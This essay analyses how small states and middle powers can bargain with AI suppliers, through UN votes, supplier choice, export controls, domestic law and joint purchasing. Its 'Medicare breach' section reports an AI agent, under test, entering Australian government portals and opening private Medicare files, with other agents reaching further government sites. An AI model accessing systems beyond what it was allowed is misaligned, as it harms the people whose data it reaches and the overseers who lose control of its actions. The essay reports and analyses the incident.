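Small states are usually defined by population. The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN, is open to countries with fewer than ten million people, though some members have grown past that since joining. Middle powers have no agreed definition. In the literature on AI, they are countries with enough industry, capital or technology to matter to suppliers, but not enough to match the United States or China. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are common examples. Singapore belongs to both groups. In *Closing Remarks by Minister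 Josephine Teo*, its digital minister spoke for "a small state" of six million people (Teo, 2026), but few small states have comparable data centres or engineers.

| Source of influence | Most small states | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the General Assembly | Strong as a group | One vote each, so they need the small states |
| Choice between suppliers | Good for free models, poor for chips and data centres | Good, unless a supplier demands exclusivity |
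| Control of something suppliers need | Only with an unusual asset, such as cheap power or a mineral | Often, through capital, energy or chip-making technology |
| Domestic law | Weak alone, because a company can leave a small market | Strong if the market is large |
| Joint purchasing and shared standards | The main way to gain scale | Useful, and they can pay for it |

### Votes in the General Assembly

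The Forum of Small States includes 108 of the UN's 193 members, or 56%. If every UN member voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes and a resolution on an important question would need 129. The Forum's members could pass the first on their own but would be 21 votes short on the second. They have no duty to vote together, however, and according to *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they come from every region and level of development.

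In 2023, 55 of them formed a smaller group to look for middle-ground positions in the negotiations on the Pact of the Future, a broad UN text that included the Global Digital Compact. When leaders met to adopt the Pact in September 2024, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, including the plan for the Panel and the Dialogue, without a vote. Under the consensus rule in Geneva, Russia could have blocked the text. The votes therefore kept the plan for both bodies intact, though neither has power over AI companies.

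### Choosing between suppliers

In November 2025 AI Singapore, the national AI programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. All three companies publish model weights, so Singapore could switch without asking permission or giving anything in return. The switch gave Singapore a model that suited its purpose, but no say in how Alibaba trains its next model.

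Kazakhstan has tried to keep its diplomatic options open with both China and the United States. It joined WAICO, China's AI organisation, and signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, which states that a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether the United States would send the letter. If Washington sends it, Kazakhstan may have to give up one membership and would then lose its bargaining position.

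### Controlling what suppliers need

The UAE has capital, energy and land for data centres, and American companies want all three. Its investments helped it obtain advanced American chips. A photograph in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a large data centre for OpenAI's Stargate project under construction in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists nationwide chatbot access in the UAE among the benefits OpenAI has offered partner countries.

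The UAE has also gained a place in AI diplomacy. Its telecommunications regulator and France's AI envoy co-wrote the summary of a 2025 meeting on AI governance (Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). The United States still chooses which companies in the UAE can import its chips without a licence. The UAE's assets brought it chips and a role as a host, but the published terms give it no say in how American developers test their models.

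A state that uses this kind of leverage can also lose it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Countries lower down the supply chain are still trying to build leverage. Vietnam, for example, wants to raise its share of the world market for assembling, packaging and testing chips from 1% to 8% in ten years.

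### Domestic law

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. But Italy had 59 million people and EU law behind it, and a company might stay out of a country of one million rather than change its product.

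A supplier's government can also oppose an importer's rules. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. Two months later President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. An importer that depends on American chips has to weigh that threat before it regulates American software.

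### Joint purchasing and shared standards

Rwanda and Singapore launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* (IMDA, 2024) in September 2024. According to allAfrica, it collects good practice from members of the Forum's digital branch on carrying out AI strategies and policies. It has chapters on basic infrastructure, developing and using AI, trust, and international partnerships. A ministry with three technical staff can use it as a starting point, and Rwanda became a co-author of guidance for a group of 108 countries. However, the Playbook does not commit governments to set the same requirements for suppliers, so suppliers have no reason to change their products because of it.

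Importing states would have more bargaining power under a joint contract. Since the late 1970s, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines through a common fund run by the Pan American Health Organization, which lets small countries pay the same price as large ones. A similar fund for AI could require testing or incident reporting in a shared contract. It would work best for services that many governments buy in much the same form, such as cloud capacity. Joint purchasing of advanced AI is still mostly a proposal.

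### The study of technological swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some middle powers can influence AI governance by brokering between the United States and China. These "technological swing states" have their own technical capacity and are not tied exclusively to either power.

Tran argues that AI is opaque because nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and because companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to disclose little. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as certificates, audits and required disclosures. Since the two powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a third state with trusted procedures might act as a certifier or translator between them.

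The study covers South Korea, Singapore and India. It uses process tracing, which follows a sequence of events to look for the mechanism connecting a cause to an outcome. It uses terms from network theory to describe each state's position but does not measure a network. The last column below adds later events.

| State | Strategy | Main evidence in the study | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay and hedging: putting off a commitment to either side | American waivers let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their plants in China | The United States replaced the waivers with annual approval for 2026 |
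| Singapore | Selective alignment: working with different powers on different subjects | Industry groups adopted its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template | In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going there |
| India | Normative intermediation: changing how others define the problem | Language on development from its 2023 G20 summit appeared in later AI negotiations | Nearly 90 governments and organisations endorsed its 2026 summit declaration, which set no limits on developers |

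The cases support the claim that such states can gain time and shape the wording of international texts. They offer much less support for the stronger claim that such states can broker limits between the United States and China. There was no case in which either country accepted a limit because a third state had vouched for the other.

Tran acknowledges that the study does not offer a full causal theory, that the governments may not have planned these strategies, and that it leaves out Brazil, Canada, Indonesia and the UAE. The study also selects states that already had influence, so we cannot learn from it how often the same strategies fail. South Korea's and Singapore's later experience suggests one way they can fail, since both governments relied on access that Washington could change by itself. Tran recognises this danger for South Korea but counts the country's place in the top tier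 of the January 2025 chip rule as partial protection. The United States abandoned that rule four months later.

### Building capacity or negotiating imports

Governments that worry about this dependence get two kinds of advice. Anton Leicht, who also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, advises middle powers to import frontier AI and stop trying to build it. He argues that even their most ambitious projects promise to match only the capacity the United States had a year earlier. A national developer can do harm if the government keeps it in business by making firms and ministries use its weaker models.

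Leicht recommends "compute for access" agreements. A government would support data centres for a foreign developer and receive guaranteed access to its models, with agreed terms for private firms as well. He distinguishes three risks that the contracts should address:

- The supplier may raise prices or withhold its best version, as a software vendor might. The buyer can protect itself by keeping the ability to switch models.
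- The supplier may ration access when computing power is scarce. Buying from several providers in different countries reduces this risk.
- The exporting government may cut the buyer off altogether. No contract removes this danger, but secure domestic data centres and a second-best developer in a friendly country would soften the blow.

Brookings puts more weight on domestic and shared capacity. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and that their governments commit to buying from one another's companies. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where the operator's legal jurisdiction can matter more than price. This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding amounts to tens of billions. The EU's programme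 for up to seven AI "gigafactories" aims for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) of public and private money, which is about 5% of what five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

Domestic projects also remain vulnerable to American decisions. Noetra, a Japanese initiative to build models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The chips should keep working if relations with the United States worsen, but Japan would need American approval to replace them or add more.

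In June 2026, American export controls required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. No import contract would have prevented that, but a government with its own data centre and a weaker downloaded model would at least have had a substitute. This is a good reason to pay for a fallback, which only has to keep essential services going and so costs far less than competing at the frontier.

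Both sides want several suppliers, software that can move between them, and a reserve, but they differ over how much to spend beyond that. For most middle powers, the case for Leicht's approach is stronger because nobody has found the money for the larger plan. Few small states can follow either course alone, because they have little electricity or capital to offer a developer. They would have to use free models, join a neighbour's agreement or buy together.

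A domestic team that can test AI models costs much less than a frontier model. It gives developers a reason to cooperate and lets a government judge what it is buying. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute received access to Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities, and published an evaluation in April 2026, while most governments had no access. British ties to American companies and agencies may have helped as much as the institute's expertise.

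### The Medicare breach

Australia, a rich US ally with about 27 million people, is better placed than most importers. But when an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government health portal in 2026, the government found out because the company told it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An agent running an unreleased OpenAI model enters a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
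| By 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the breach |
| Early September | Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, meets Sam Altman |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

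*In Australia the date of the breach was 19 June.*

During OpenAI's evaluation of the model, the agent was looking for data on public health spending. It visited three government websites, where it collected public information and opened private files of general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI says the agent did not reach personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company discovered the breach while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.

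Australia therefore went 84 days without being told, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. The government then took nine days after receiving the email to inform the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the delay from about 100 pages of official messages. Parliament received these messages on 23 November after a request by Senator Fatima Payman, not through the inquiry into AI.

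A joint committee of 12 members of parliament held the inquiry, which mainly obtained testimony. Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon confirmed OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

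OpenAI also promised to notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information, and to review its agents' testing back to November 2025. In a sign of some change, it had already reported another breach, of a system in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that disclosure was currently up to them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

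The rapid review, which the government had ordered separately, went further. Companies would have to report AI incidents within a set time. A new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose large penalties. The government will also consider creating a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty, because the agent reportedly broke no existing law. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

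OpenAI was running the unreleased model for its own tests, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. The planned rules would also cover how companies develop their models. Australia can hope to enforce them against an American developer because the developer wants to do business there. A small state has less leverage, and probably could not count on a senior executive visiting to apologise. Even Australia would depend on the company to detect a breach and report it honestly, unless Australian agencies become much better at spotting such agents.

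### What small states asked for at the Dialogue

The first Dialogue opened 18 days after the Medicare breach, but no government knew about the breach at the time, and small states had other priorities. Uruguay, which has about 3.5 million people, spoke for the Group of 77 and China. The group also includes large countries such as India and Brazil, so its statement (Group of 77, 2026) shows what many small states were willing to support, but not necessarily what each wanted most.

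The statement called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked governments to make capacity-building permanent, including support for universities and regulators, and to find voluntary finance for it. It also asked for the Dialogue to connect countries with practical help and for UN bodies to work together more closely. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries risked lasting dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data. *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention* (Teo, 2026) drew on Singapore's experience and listed reliable infrastructure and access to good data as the first requirements.

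These requests do mention safety. The Group of 77 endorsed human oversight, transparency and accountability, but added that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". A government could use that condition as an excuse to avoid safety rules, but the need for support is real. A country without technical staff cannot check whether a hospital's AI system is safe, so funding its regulators would promote safety as well as access.

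Access to technology and access to safety information compete more when a government has to choose what to bargain for. A ministry that needs computing power may not use its leverage to get test results. The Group of 77 asked for technology transfer, finance and "policy space", meaning freedom to set national policy, but did not ask that developers report incidents to affected countries or let them see safety tests before release. A duty to report incidents would place little burden on suppliers, and after the Medicare breach small states have a strong reason to add it to their requests for the next session in May 2027.

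### Whether importers strengthen common rules

Importing states have cast most of the votes for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and a treaty without the major powers would depend on these states. They can also demand safeguards in their own markets, as Italy did and Australia plans to do. If several large markets require the same incident report, a developer may find it simpler to prepare a single report for everybody.

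But importers also compete with one another. Chatham House notes that countries could offer AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access or help with infrastructure. Suppose a company will build one data centre in one of two countries, and hosting it is worth 10 to either. Each country can require operators to report large training runs, a safeguard it values at 2. If both require reports, each has an even chance of getting the data centre and can expect 5 + 2 = 7. If only one drops the requirement, it wins the data centre and gets 10, while the other gets 2. If both drop it, each can expect 5. Each country does better by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, so both drop it and can expect 5 instead of 7.

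A shared rule would solve this if enough of the likely hosts adopted it. Neighbours could agree on one, or the exporting country could attach the same reporting duty to every shipment of chips, so that no importer gained by leaving it out. The problem is smaller for rules on selling AI to a country's residents, because a company that moves a planned data centre abroad must still follow those rules to sell to them.

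Some governments can also resist the pressure alone. Australia wants American AI investment, and AI companies wanted looser copyright law so they could train models on books and music. According to ČT24, the government refused to give OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption, so they have to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. A poorer country competing for its first large data centre would find it harder to refuse.
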